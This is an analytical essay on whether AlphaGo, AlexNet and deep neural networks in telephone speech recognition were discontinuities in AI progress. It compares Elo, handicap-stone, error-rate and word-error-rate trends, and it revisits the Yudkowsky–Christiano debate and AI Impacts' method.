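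But most of the gain from hardware came from adding a second graphics card, which raised the rating by 557 points, probably because a single card could not evaluate positions fast enough for the search's forty parallel threads. Going from 8 cards to 280, with forty times as many CPUs, added only 278 points. The cluster that beat Fan Hui was about 250 points better than a single machine with eight cards, which was already 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone.

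Brundage proposed running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's to separate the effects of hardware and software. In a 2008 test that Grace reported, each doubling of computation added about 100 Elo points to a Go program. AlphaGo's 1,202 processors are a little over five doublings from Crazy Stone's 32, so the cluster might have raised Crazy Stone's rating to roughly 2,450. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui would still have been about 700 points stronger, which is three and a half years of progress. The real gap was probably larger, since the gain from each doubling shrinks as programs get stronger.

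DeepMind's tests with parts of the program switched off show where the rest came from. Without either network, AlphaGo had a rating of 1457, almost 500 points below Crazy Stone, whose playouts contained more hand-written Go knowledge. Adding the policy network raised AlphaGo to 2416, and adding the value network raised it to 2890. Measured from Crazy Stone, the policy network therefore put AlphaGo about 2.4 years ahead of its rivals, the value network added another 2.4 years and the cluster 1.3. The split between the networks depends on the order in which they are added, because each makes the other more useful. With the value network but not the policy network, the rating was 2077. Still, a large part of the jump came from the policy network, an idea that other Go programmers had been using since late 2014. Facebook's darkforest and the experimental Zen were improving quickly for the same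 reason, but they were not in DeepMind's tournament. If the baseline were one rank (230 points) higher to allow for them, the first step would shrink from 6.1 years to 4.9.

The later gains did not come from using more hardware during play. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each ran on 4 TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Lee's network design with the new one, using the same training data for both. Switching to residual networks, a design from image recognition that lets input bypass groups of layers, improved AlphaGo by over 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Those two changes are enough to explain the entire improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master.

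### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

On 27 January 2016, the day of DeepMind's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that AI could advance very abruptly, wrote that AlphaGo had broken from the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. He attributed this observation to the paper's authors, but they had not made it. The abstract calls the defeat of a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", which describes an opinion, and the paper doesn't fit a trend to earlier programs' results. It cites three works for that opinion. Two are from 2000 and 2002, so the decade they allowed for had ended well before 2015. The third is a 2014 *Wired* article in which Coulom gave his ten-year estimate.

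In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom did extrapolate a trend, writing that Go programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. Taking a decade at that rate would mean programs were about ten ranks behind, but on Wedd's scale the top professionals were about three stones above Zen at the time. The trend therefore didn't support his estimate of a decade, which was a common guess in 2014.

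Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the size of the jump in September 2021, in a long written debate about how suddenly AI will advance. Christiano found the version that played Fan Hui close to trend. He put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan. AlphaGo was 4 to 5 stones stronger about four years later, and he attributed one of those stones to its extra computing power. That is about what one would have expected at one stone a year. He was more impressed by the roughly 8 further stones that DeepMind's best system gained next. That put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend, of which he thought computing power explained about three, and he suggested calling it 6 years ahead of schedule. He would still grant 5 years after allowing for some exaggeration in DeepMind's ratings.

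Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress. He said Elo was the obvious measure of playing strength, and that someone who recalculates in stones afterward may have searched for the measure that makes the past look predictable. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps. Going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years also seemed to him an enormous step, and he wondered whether the 5 dan rating had depended on favourable conditions such as short time limits. That last doubt has some basis, since Zen got its highest early ranks in fast games. He was also astonished by the 8 stones, since he would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player could not give Lee Sedol nine stones and win.

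Christiano answered that by "stone" he had meant only a fixed number of Elo points, the number one stone is worth among amateurs. He then redid the calculation in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 program, which is 16 years of progress at 200 points a year. Since only five years had passed, it was 11 years ahead of trend. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more for inflated ratings, which gave 7 to 9 years, but said his best guess overall was probably 10. He agreed that this was a lot more than 5, and said he had also understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level.

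This final figure is close to the 10.7 years in the table and has the same limitation: it combines all four versions of AlphaGo, so it measures how far ahead of everyone else DeepMind was by October 2017. It is the right number for judging how far a well-funded team can pull ahead of a field within two years. But it is consistent with Christiano's first finding that the version that beat Fan Hui was only a little early, and no one in the exchange identifies a single result that was ten years ahead of trend.

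AI Impacts did not study Go, but its article on AGI discusses a related claim, that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability of one system to play several games. The group had not investigated the claim and doubted that such a discontinuity would mean much, because it was unclear whether anyone had worked on that measure before, and because one jump among many AI results would not raise the odds of another by much.

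### Stones against Elo points

Yudkowsky's objection matters because a stone does not correspond to a fixed number of Elo points. Strong players make fewer mistakes, so a small advantage decides their games more reliably. In *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* (2020), a Go forum discussion, the member gennan used European players' historical results to value one rank at about 50 Elo points around 10 kyu, 100 around 1 dan and 200 around 7 dan. The value of a rank grows without limit as play approaches perfection.

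In DeepMind's own results, too, a free move was worth more to a stronger program. In some games the team gave three rival programs four handicap stones, which under its rules amounted to three free moves. The handicap raised Pachi's rating by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597. One free move was therefore worth about 150 points to Pachi, at 2 dan, and about 200 to Crazy Stone, at 6 dan.

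If gennan's figures are right, a steady gain of one stone a year means about 50 Elo points a year when programs are weak and 200 a year when they approach professional strength. Extending the trend in stones therefore predicts rising yearly Elo gains, which makes AlphaGo look less sudden than it does against the low past rate found by averaging Elo gains over several decades.

The choice matters most for the later versions. AlphaGo Zero was 2,041 points stronger than the Fan Hui version. At 230 points a stone that is about 9 stones, but at AlphaGo's level a stone must be worth much more. If it were worth 500 points on average, the gain would be about 4 stones and the whole lead over Crazy Stone about 9. At one stone a year, AlphaGo Zero would then have been under 4 years ahead of a 2012 baseline, not 10.7. The figure of 500 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many stones separate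 AlphaGo Zero from the Fan Hui version. But it shows that both men had a point. Yudkowsky was right to doubt the 8 stones, but the jump is much smaller in real stones than in Elo, the measure he preferred.

Elo better measures how often a program wins, while handicap stones come closer to measuring how much better its moves are. Stones also have a limit, because a perfect player could give a top professional only so many. On the same forum, lightvector estimated that each point of score by which a program falls short of perfect play corresponds to at most about 400 Elo points. A handicap stone is worth about 14 points of score, so near perfect play a single stone could be worth thousands of Elo points. A program could then seem to make decades of progress in Elo by fixing mistakes that no human would notice.

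### How far the top ratings can be trusted

Christiano's other correction was for self-play. A program learns a good deal about the weaknesses of closely related programs, so it can beat an earlier version of itself by a much wider margin than it would beat an unrelated opponent of the same strength. Ratings from games within one family of programs therefore overstate the family's improvement. Silver and colleagues acknowledged the problem and included AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because the ratings would otherwise be unrealistically high.

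Few games tie AlphaGo's ratings to human ratings, and they anchor only the lower part of the scale. Fan Hui played ten games against one version, and Lee Sedol played five against another, winning one. Ratings above AlphaGo Lee's 3739 rest on games between programs. The 60 online wins against professionals help little, because a player who never loses could be 700 or 2,000 points stronger than the opposition. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post about AlphaGo's successors, points out that AlphaGo Zero's rating is over 1,500 points above the best human ratings. Taken literally, this means the best human would win about one game in 5,600, which is too rare for any match to test.

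There are signs of inflation even in the 2016 tournament. AlphaGo on one machine is rated 364 points above Crazy Stone with a four-stone handicap, which predicts that AlphaGo would win 89% of their games, but it won 77%. Against Zen with the same handicap, the ratings predict 94%, but AlphaGo won 86%. The ratings agree much better with the match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, where a gap of 327 points predicts 87% and AlphaGo Zero won 89 games out of 100. But those two programs share a network design and a training method, so their match could not reveal inflation that comes from games between closely related programs.

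If the rivals are dated to 2012 and the 3,256-point lead is too large by as little as 140 points, the total falls below ten years, which changes the verdict on the whole run. If the rivals are dated to 2015, the lead would have to be too large by more than 850 points. The estimate for the first step, from Crazy Stone to the Fan Hui version, is more reliable because it is based on games against several unrelated programs and a human.

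Elo also assumes that one number can describe a player's strength, so that a player who beats a strong opponent should beat a weak one even more easily. Lee Sedol's single win suggested that this assumption did not hold for AlphaGo, because he won after finding a flaw in the program's play. AlphaGo Zero later beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. In the forum discussion, a member called Sorin said that such a lopsided score looked to him more like one program repeatedly exploiting a bug in the other than like a difference in skill. AlphaGo Zero's own knowledge was also uneven. It learned to read ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons, only late in its training.

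Today's best Go programs are far better than human players. KataGo, which anyone can download, is among the strongest and uses the same general method as AlphaGo Zero. In 2022, though, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than nine games in ten, even though ordinary amateurs could beat it. It won by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo treated as safe, then capturing the ring. In early 2023 one of the researchers, a strong amateur, used the same trick without a computer's help and beat KataGo in nearly every game. Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle in which the amateur beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and professionals beat the amateur. A rating of 5185 predicts results against opponents like those in DeepMind's tournament, but it can be badly wrong about an opponent who plays in a way that is new to the program.

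## AlexNet and the ImageNet error rate

The ImageNet contest had run only twice before AlexNet entered it, so AlexNet's baseline has only two data points. AlphaGo, by comparison, can be measured against about thirty years of earlier Go programs.

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which people have sorted into almost 22,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017 a yearly contest used 1,000 of the categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked. Each team trained its program on about 1.2 million labelled images, then ran it on test images without seeing their labels. Each image had one official label, but many photographs show several things, so a program could offer five labels per image. The *top-5 error rate* is the share of images for which none of the five was the official label. Stricter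 and more lenient ways of counting mistakes ranked the teams in the same order.

The 2010 winner, from NEC Labs and two American universities, had an error rate of 28.2%. The 2011 winner, from Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE), had a rate of 25.8%. Both programs worked in stages that engineers had designed by hand. They first described small patches of the image with fixed formulas and combined the descriptions into one long list of numbers. A fairly simple classifier then learned which lists went with which label.

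In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the neural network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. It started from raw pixel values and learned every stage of its processing from the labelled images. AlexNet is a *convolutional* network. Each unit in its early layers takes input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so it doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of the image. It had 60 million weights, enough to memorise much of its training data. To prevent this, the team used dropout, which switches off random units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for computer games.

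AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The Toronto team also entered a version trained on extra ImageNet pictures, which reached 15.3%, but 16.4% is the fairer figure to compare with earlier winners because those winners used only the contest's own images.

### Three, four or six years ahead

AI Impacts compared AlexNet with the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet winners on the raw error rate, its logarithm and its reciprocal. It calculated the past rate of progress from the single year between those two winners, and AlexNet came one year after the second.

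| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Past rate per year | AlexNet's gain | Years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | −1.83 | −1.95 | −2.61 | −0.128 | −0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal (images per mistake) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

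These round to AI Impacts' figures of 3, 4 and 6 years. If the old trend had continued, programs would have reached a 16.4% error rate in about 2015, 2016 or 2018, depending on the scale. The version of AlexNet with a 15.3% error rate would be 3.4, 4.9 or 7.1 years ahead of the trend.

The past rate is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to either of them. Changing one of the earlier results by a single percentage point gives the following years ahead of trend:

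| Change | Error rate | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 2010 winner at 27.2% | 5.7 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| 2010 winner at 29.2% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 2011 winner at 24.8% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2011 winner at 26.8% | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

If the 2011 winner had made one more mistake per hundred images, AlexNet would have been a substantial discontinuity on the reciprocal scale. If it had made one fewer, AlexNet would have been about three years ahead of the trend at most.

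### What two points leave open

The 2010 and 2011 results can't show whether the winning error was falling linearly or exponentially, because a straight line and an exponential curve both fit any two points exactly. Two results are also too few to show how much it usually varied from year to year. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous".

The test set had 100,000 images, so chance in their selection has little effect on the error rates. Russakovsky and colleagues give a 99.9% confidence interval of about half a percentage point either way for the Tokyo program's 26.2%. Differences in who entered each year matter more. Eleven teams took part in 2010 but only four in 2011, and NEC, the 2010 winner, did not enter in 2011. XRCE won that year after cutting its own error rate from 33.6% to 25.8%. At that pace, AlexNet's gain would be little more than a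 year of progress. But XRCE was partly catching up with what NEC could already do, so it improved faster than the record did. The Tokyo group improved even more in 2012, by 9.8 points, but only reached about XRCE's 2011 error rate.

The test also changed. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added many more dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the size of the dataset stayed the same. However, XRCE's error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012. The team may have entered a different program, but it is unlikely to have got worse, so the new categories were probably harder. If they would have raised both earlier winners' errors by the same 1.3 percentage points, AlexNet was 3.5, 4.9 or 7.0 years ahead, a little more than AI Impacts found.

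The 2012 results also suggest that the older methods had stalled. The three best programs after AlexNet had error rates of 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%, and none beat the 2011 winner. If we take the runner-up's score as the point the old trend had reached by 2012, progress had been 2 points in two years. On that trend, AlexNet was 9.8 years ahead on the raw error rate, 12.7 on its logarithm and 16.9 on its reciprocal, with no elapsed time to subtract because both results are from 2012. This baseline compares a result on the 2010 categories with one on the 2012 categories, but AI Impacts' baseline also mixes categories. The size of the discontinuity is therefore anywhere from about 2 to 17 years, depending on choices that can't be made from the data alone. Whatever its size, the discontinuity was not robust in AI Impacts' sense.

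### Older contests and earlier networks

One possible longer baseline is PASCAL VOC, a contest in recognising 20 kinds of object that ran from 2005 to 2012. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, scores all entries from 2009 to 2012 on the same 2009 test images, which avoids the problem of a changing test. But VOC measured average precision, which rewards a program for ranking images that contain an object above those that don't, and this can't be converted to a top-5 error rate. Part of the progress must also have come from the increase in training images, from 4,332 in 2008 to 11,540 in 2012.

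The 2012 VOC results do show that AlexNet's lead over the runner-up was not unique. The best VOC entry averaged about 82% across the 20 categories and the next best about 74%, so the winner fell short of a perfect score by about two thirds as much as the runner-up. AlexNet's error rate was a little under two thirds of its runner-up's.

The small size of VOC also helps to explain why AlexNet has such a short baseline. AlexNet had 60 million weights, or about 47 for every ImageNet training image. With VOC, it would have had about 5,200 per training image, and it would probably have memorised the images if trained on them alone. The large dataset that made AlexNet possible came with the ImageNet contest, which was too new to have a long record of earlier results.

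AlexNet's method was not new, either. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) reported that convolutional networks trained on graphics cards had the best published results on three smaller tests. Their error rates were 0.35% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 2.53% on NORB (toy objects) and 19.51% on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). The same Swiss laboratory won a contest in recognising German traffic signs that year. Its follow-up paper, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), describes a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of adjustable weights, one fewer than AlexNet.

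AlexNet mostly added scale, along with refinements such as dropout. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, while AlexNet trained on 1.28 million images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 1,250 times as many pixels in total. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), the contest had no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. Hinton and fellow deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio later recalled that most computer vision researchers had largely given up on convolutional networks before that contest. Part of the jump on ImageNet was therefore due to delay. If someone had entered a decent convolutional network in 2011, the record would have fallen in two smaller steps.

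### A jump or a change of pace?

The contest continued for five years after AlexNet. The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those for 2015 and 2017 come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error rate | Cut from the previous winner listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
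| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 37% in two years |

After AlexNet, the error rate kept falling faster than before, so AlexNet was not a one-time jump. At the old pace of 9% a year, the rate would have fallen from 16.4% to about 10.5% by 2017, but it fell to 2.25%. From 2012 to 2015 the winners cut errors by an average of 40% a year, slightly more than AlexNet had. On the logarithmic scale, AlexNet's result was therefore an ordinary first year of a faster trend. AI Impacts' rule, which starts a new trend after two surprises in a row, would also start one here, because the 2013 winner was ahead of the old rate too, by 2.8 years.

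The raw error rate gives more support to the idea of a jump. AlexNet's drop of 9.4 points was the largest in the contest's history. The next three drops were 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1 points, all larger than the 2.4-point drop before AlexNet. But an error rate of 16.4% can fall by 9.4 points only once, so this comparison favours the earlier result. The reciprocal of the error rate, or images per mistake, is the measure that makes AlexNet look most sudden compared with earlier winners, but also least remarkable compared with later ones. AlexNet added 2.2 images per mistake, and the next three winners added 2.4, 6.4 and 13.1.

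Progress on the contest's other long-running task, which required programs to locate the object as well as name it, looks more like a jump followed by steady improvement. AlexNet cut the best error rate by 20%, from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2%. The next two winners cut it by 13%, to 29.9%, and then by 15%, to 25.3%. There is only one result from before AlexNet, so nobody can say how fast the old methods were improving.

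On the main task, the evidence favours a lasting change in pace, with at most a modest jump at its start. But the method improved at the same time as far more people began working on the problem. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than the 21 in the first three contests combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. At least nine of them beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate. In 2014, 36 teams entered. The results do not show how much of the faster progress came from the networks and how much from the extra teams.

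### Why the error rate stopped being useful

Russakovsky and colleagues also measured human error rates. One person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%. A second practised on only 100 and had an error rate of about 12%, often because they didn't realise that the right category was one of the options. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19% for five people without this kind of training. AlexNet was the first entry to beat that, and ResNet beat the better-trained person three years later. "Superhuman" here means better than one person who had practised. On 204 images that both trained people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%.

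The contest retired its classification task after 2017 because, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts it, the benchmark's job was "essentially done". The AI Index (2019) continued to track progress using published scores on the 2012 validation images. The labels for those images are public, so researchers can tune a program until it happens to do well on them, which would be harder with a secret test. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) notes that people still did better than recognition programs in real-world use, even when the programs scored high on the standard tests.

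Mistakes in the labels matter more as the error rate falls. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%, which is about a fiftieth of AlexNet's error rate but more than an eighth of SENet's. Ambiguous pictures are a bigger problem. GoogLeNet made about 102 mistakes on the same images, and the researchers attributed 24 of them to pictures with many objects and no clear sign of which one the label referred to. Including the wrong labels, about 1.9 points of GoogLeNet's 6.8% error on the sample had more to do with the labelling than with recognition.

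A later network can get below 1.9% by learning which object the labellers tended to pick, so that figure isn't a hard floor. But the 2017 winner was close enough to it that one can't tell from the error rate whether progress had slowed. The published error rate fell by 37% between 2015 and 2017, but if one subtracts 1.9 points from both results, the fall is about 80%. The error rate can also overstate progress, since a network that learns the labellers' habits improves its score without recognising objects any better. When researchers relabelled the validation images more carefully in 2020, they found that recent networks had gained substantially less than they had appeared to under the original labels. These problems hardly affect AlexNet's own result, since subtracting 1.9 points from the error rates for 2010, 2011 and 2012 changes its lead on the logarithmic scale only from 4.1 years to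 4.2.

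## Deep neural networks in speech recognition

Speech recognition has a much longer record than ImageNet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested speech programs regularly for two decades, and the chart of error rates in NIST's *Speech to Text* begins in 1988. A gap in the data is part of the reason progress seems slow in the 2000s, after fast progress in the 1990s and before a sudden improvement in 2011, when Microsoft researchers put a deep neural network into a recogniser for telephone calls. The size of the 2011 jump depends heavily on how one fills that gap.

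### Word errors on the telephone

The standard measure is the *word error rate*. A person transcribes a recording, a scoring program lines up the recogniser's transcript with the human one, and the error rate is

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the human transcript

NIST (2000) reported that Cambridge University's program misrecognized 15.2% of the words, missed 7.7% and added extra words amounting to 2.5%, for a total word error rate of 25.4%. A very bad program can have an error rate above 100% because extra words count as errors.

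Much of that test came from Switchboard, a collection of more than 2,900 telephone calls in which about 550 American speakers talked with strangers about a set topic. The rest came from CallHome, a collection of calls between relatives and close friends, which are harder to transcribe.

*Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland et al., 2003) gives the first reported error rate on Switchboard, from 1993, as about 78%. This is a poor starting point for a trend, because the 1993 researchers mainly wanted to identify topics and speakers and trained on only a small part of the collection. Later results are hard to compare because NIST kept changing the test recordings. For example, Cambridge's 2002 program had an error rate of 16.4% on one set of Switchboard calls and 29.2% on calls from a follow-up collection.

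The safest evidence of progress comes from pairs of programs that transcribed the same recordings:

| Period | Programs | Cut in errors | Cut per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 to 1998 | Cambridge | almost 20% | almost 20% |
| 1998 to 2000 | Cambridge | 11% | 6% |
| 2001 to 2002 | Cambridge | 11% (27.3% to 24.2%) | 11% |
| 2003 to 2004 | Best of 2003, then IBM | 21% (20.4% to 16.1%) | 21% |

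The two earliest cuts in error rate come from Cambridge abstracts by Hain, Woodland and colleagues (1999, 2000). The 2001 error rate is from Woodland, Evermann and colleagues (2002), *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard system*. Three of the four rows are all from Cambridge, but Cambridge had the lowest error rate of any entrant in 2000 and 2002, so its progress is a reasonable guide to the record.

Error rates here did not plateau in the early 2000s. The largest cut came in 2004, near the end of a research programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had started in 2002. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) credits IBM's gain to better methods and about ten times as much training data (2,100 hours). *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues,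 2005) reports that another entry, by the American company BBN and the French laboratory LIMSI, improved by 22.8% in the same year.

NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists English telephone speech for the last time in autumn 2004, and the tests of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings. A flat line through the later 2000s is therefore not based on NIST telephone results. The best evidence that progress was slow comes from IBM. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) states that error rates on Switchboard had been 14% "just a few years ago". Nine years before the Microsoft result, Cambridge had already reached 16.4% on Switchboard calls from the 2000 test.

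### What the network replaced

A recogniser of that period described the sound with a few dozen numbers every hundredth of a second. It broke words into basic sounds, or phonemes, and each phoneme into three successive states. A phoneme's sound depends on its neighbours, so the recogniser needed many versions of each state. Microsoft's Switchboard system had 9,304 states in total. The recogniser used three components to find the words. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) described how speech moves from one state to the next over time. A language model gave the probability of each sequence of words. The acoustic model estimated how well each state fitted the sound at each moment.

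For decades the acoustic model had usually been a *Gaussian mixture model* (GMM), which describes the sounds belonging to a state as a sum of bell curves. Microsoft's old system had 40 curves per state. The new one had a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units. Its input was the current slice of sound together with the five before it and the five after it, and its output was a probability for each of the 9,304 states. The HMM needs the probability of the sound given the state, so the system reversed the network's output with Bayes' rule:

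p(sound | state) ∝ p(state | sound) ÷ p(state)

The HMM and the language model stayed the same. Even the network's training labels came from the old recogniser, which had matched each slice of the training recordings to an HMM state.

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported that switching to deep neural networks cut the word error rate by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%, on part of NIST's 2003 telephone test.

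Researchers had tried neural networks with one hidden layer for speech recognition about twenty years earlier, but the gains were too small to displace GMMs. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng et al., 2012), a joint article by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, breaks down the Switchboard result and shows why depth mattered. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the GMM. Giving it the neighbouring slices of sound lowered the rate to 25.7%, and spreading the same number of weights over seven layers lowered it to 19.6%. The rest of the improvement came from better labels and the removal of two thirds of the weights.

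### A strong baseline, but not the strongest

The joint article compares networks with GMMs on five tasks, one of them with two test sets:

| Task | Hours of training speech | GMM error | Network error | Cut in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with far more data) | 12.3% | 23% |
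| Bing voice search (share of sentences with an error) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The network outperformed the GMM on every task, at three companies, so a fluke or a badly chosen test is very unlikely. But the gain ranges from 7% to 33%, and its size seems to depend heavily on how much work had gone into the GMM. IBM's broadcast news system adapted to each speaker and had been through several rounds of refinement. The Switchboard GMM had some of that refinement but did not adapt to individual speakers and went through each call only once.

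Another IBM experiment supports this explanation. It compared an ordinary GMM with one that used a network to produce better inputs, at each stage of refinement. With 50 hours of training speech, the network cut the error rate by 17% at the earliest stage, from 24.8% to 20.6%, and by 7% after the last stage. With 430 hours, the reduction after the last stage was only 3%. The network and the older refinements provided some of the same improvements.

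The best GMM systems of the day also did much better than 27.4%. One that adapted to speakers, made several passes over each call and was trained on 2,000 hours of speech had an error rate of 18.6% on the same test, almost the same as the network's. On the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, the network had an error rate of 16.1%, compared with 16.4% for Cambridge's 2002 program on calls from the same test. IBM's 2004 program had already reached 16.1% on the whole 2003 test, but that comparison is rougher because Seide and colleagues used only part of the test.

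Still, the 2011 result was not trivial. Cambridge's 2002 program used six passes and three parallel sets of models, took about 320 seconds of computing for each second of speech, and had been tuned on the same calls. The network did as well in a single pass, with about a seventh of the training speech that the best GMM system used. But the 33% is the network's improvement over a GMM in the same simple recogniser, not over the previous record.

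### Two years, four years or twenty-two

The table below shows years ahead of trend on the logarithmic scale, assuming that IBM's 14% was the record in 2011. In the column for the 2011 network, the previous record is its GMM, and no time is assumed to have passed between them. The other two columns measure progress from the 14% record and subtract the years since 2011, so each combines the gains from several successive records.

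| Past trend | Cut per year | 2011 network (27.4% to 18.5%) | IBM in 2015 (8.0%) | Microsoft in 2017 (5.1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 to 2002 (78% to 16.4%) | 15.9% | 2.3 years ahead | 0.8 behind | 0.2 behind |
| 1993 to 2011 (78% to 14%) | 9.1% | 4.1 ahead | 1.9 ahead | 4.6 ahead |
| 2002 to 2011 (16.4% to 14%) | 1.7% | 22 ahead | 28 ahead | 51 ahead |

Measured against the trend since 1993, the network was about four years ahead. Measured against the trend of the 2000s alone, it was 22 years ahead, a substantial discontinuity, and Microsoft's 2017 result was half a century ahead. These figures come from dividing the same improvement by different annual rates of progress, and when the rate is close to zero, almost any improvement counts as decades of progress.

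As with AlexNet, small changes in the earlier results change the estimate a lot. If the 2011 record was 15% instead of 14%, the estimate for the network rises from 22 years to 40. If the record was 13%, the estimate falls to 15 years. If the 21% cut in error in 2004 also applied to the Switchboard calls from the 2000 test, the record on those calls would already have been about 13% in 2004. Progress since then would be zero or negative, and the number of years would be infinite or meaningless.

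The longer baselines start from the 78% figure, which is weak, but comparisons on identical recordings give similar results. In those comparisons the error rate fell by 6% to 21% a year, which puts the network about 2 to 7 years ahead. Measured on the raw error rate, the network is 2.5 years ahead of the trend over the whole record and 33 years ahead of the trend in the 2000s, so the choice of scale matters far less here than the choice of baseline.

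Strictly applying AI Impacts' method would give a worse result than any of these figures, because it compares each record with the previous one. The network's 16.1% error rate in 2011 improved on the 2002 record of 16.4% by only about a fifth of a year's progress at the long-run rate. Nine years had passed, so the network was almost nine years late. This comparison is unfair to a deliberately simple recogniser, but it does mean that the network's 33% reduction in errors was not a discontinuity in the record.

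### Down to the human error rate

The record error rate began to fall quickly once companies built full speech recognisers around neural networks. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015, 23% lower than its previous best. According to Saon and colleagues, the rate had fallen to 6.6% and then 5.8% by the end of 2016.

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its speech recognition program had reached human level. It had measured human transcribers on the same test, and their error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on the CallHome ones. Its program did very slightly better on both. IBM put the human error rate on Switchboard lower, at 5.1%, and in 2017 it reported a program at 5.5%, still short of that, as Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* describes. In August 2017 Microsoft matched IBM's 5.1% figure and claimed parity again, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition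 Tech Sets New Record* (2017). Microsoft attributed the year's 12% improvement to better acoustic and language models and to new ways of combining them.

The disputed gap between 5.5% and 5.1% on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test is fewer than 175 words, since the whole test, including CallHome, has just under 43,000. People disagree about mumbled words and half-finished sentences in casual speech, so the human error rate depends on how carefully the transcribers work and on who wrote the reference transcript.

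By 2022 the lowest published error rate on Switchboard was 4.3%. The paper reporting it acknowledged that most of the test speakers also appear in the training data, that researchers had tuned their settings on the test, and that the human error rate might have been overestimated. The error rate had fallen by only 3% to 4% a year since 2017, but with so many confounders at such low error rates, it is hard to know whether the recognisers or the test had reached their limit.

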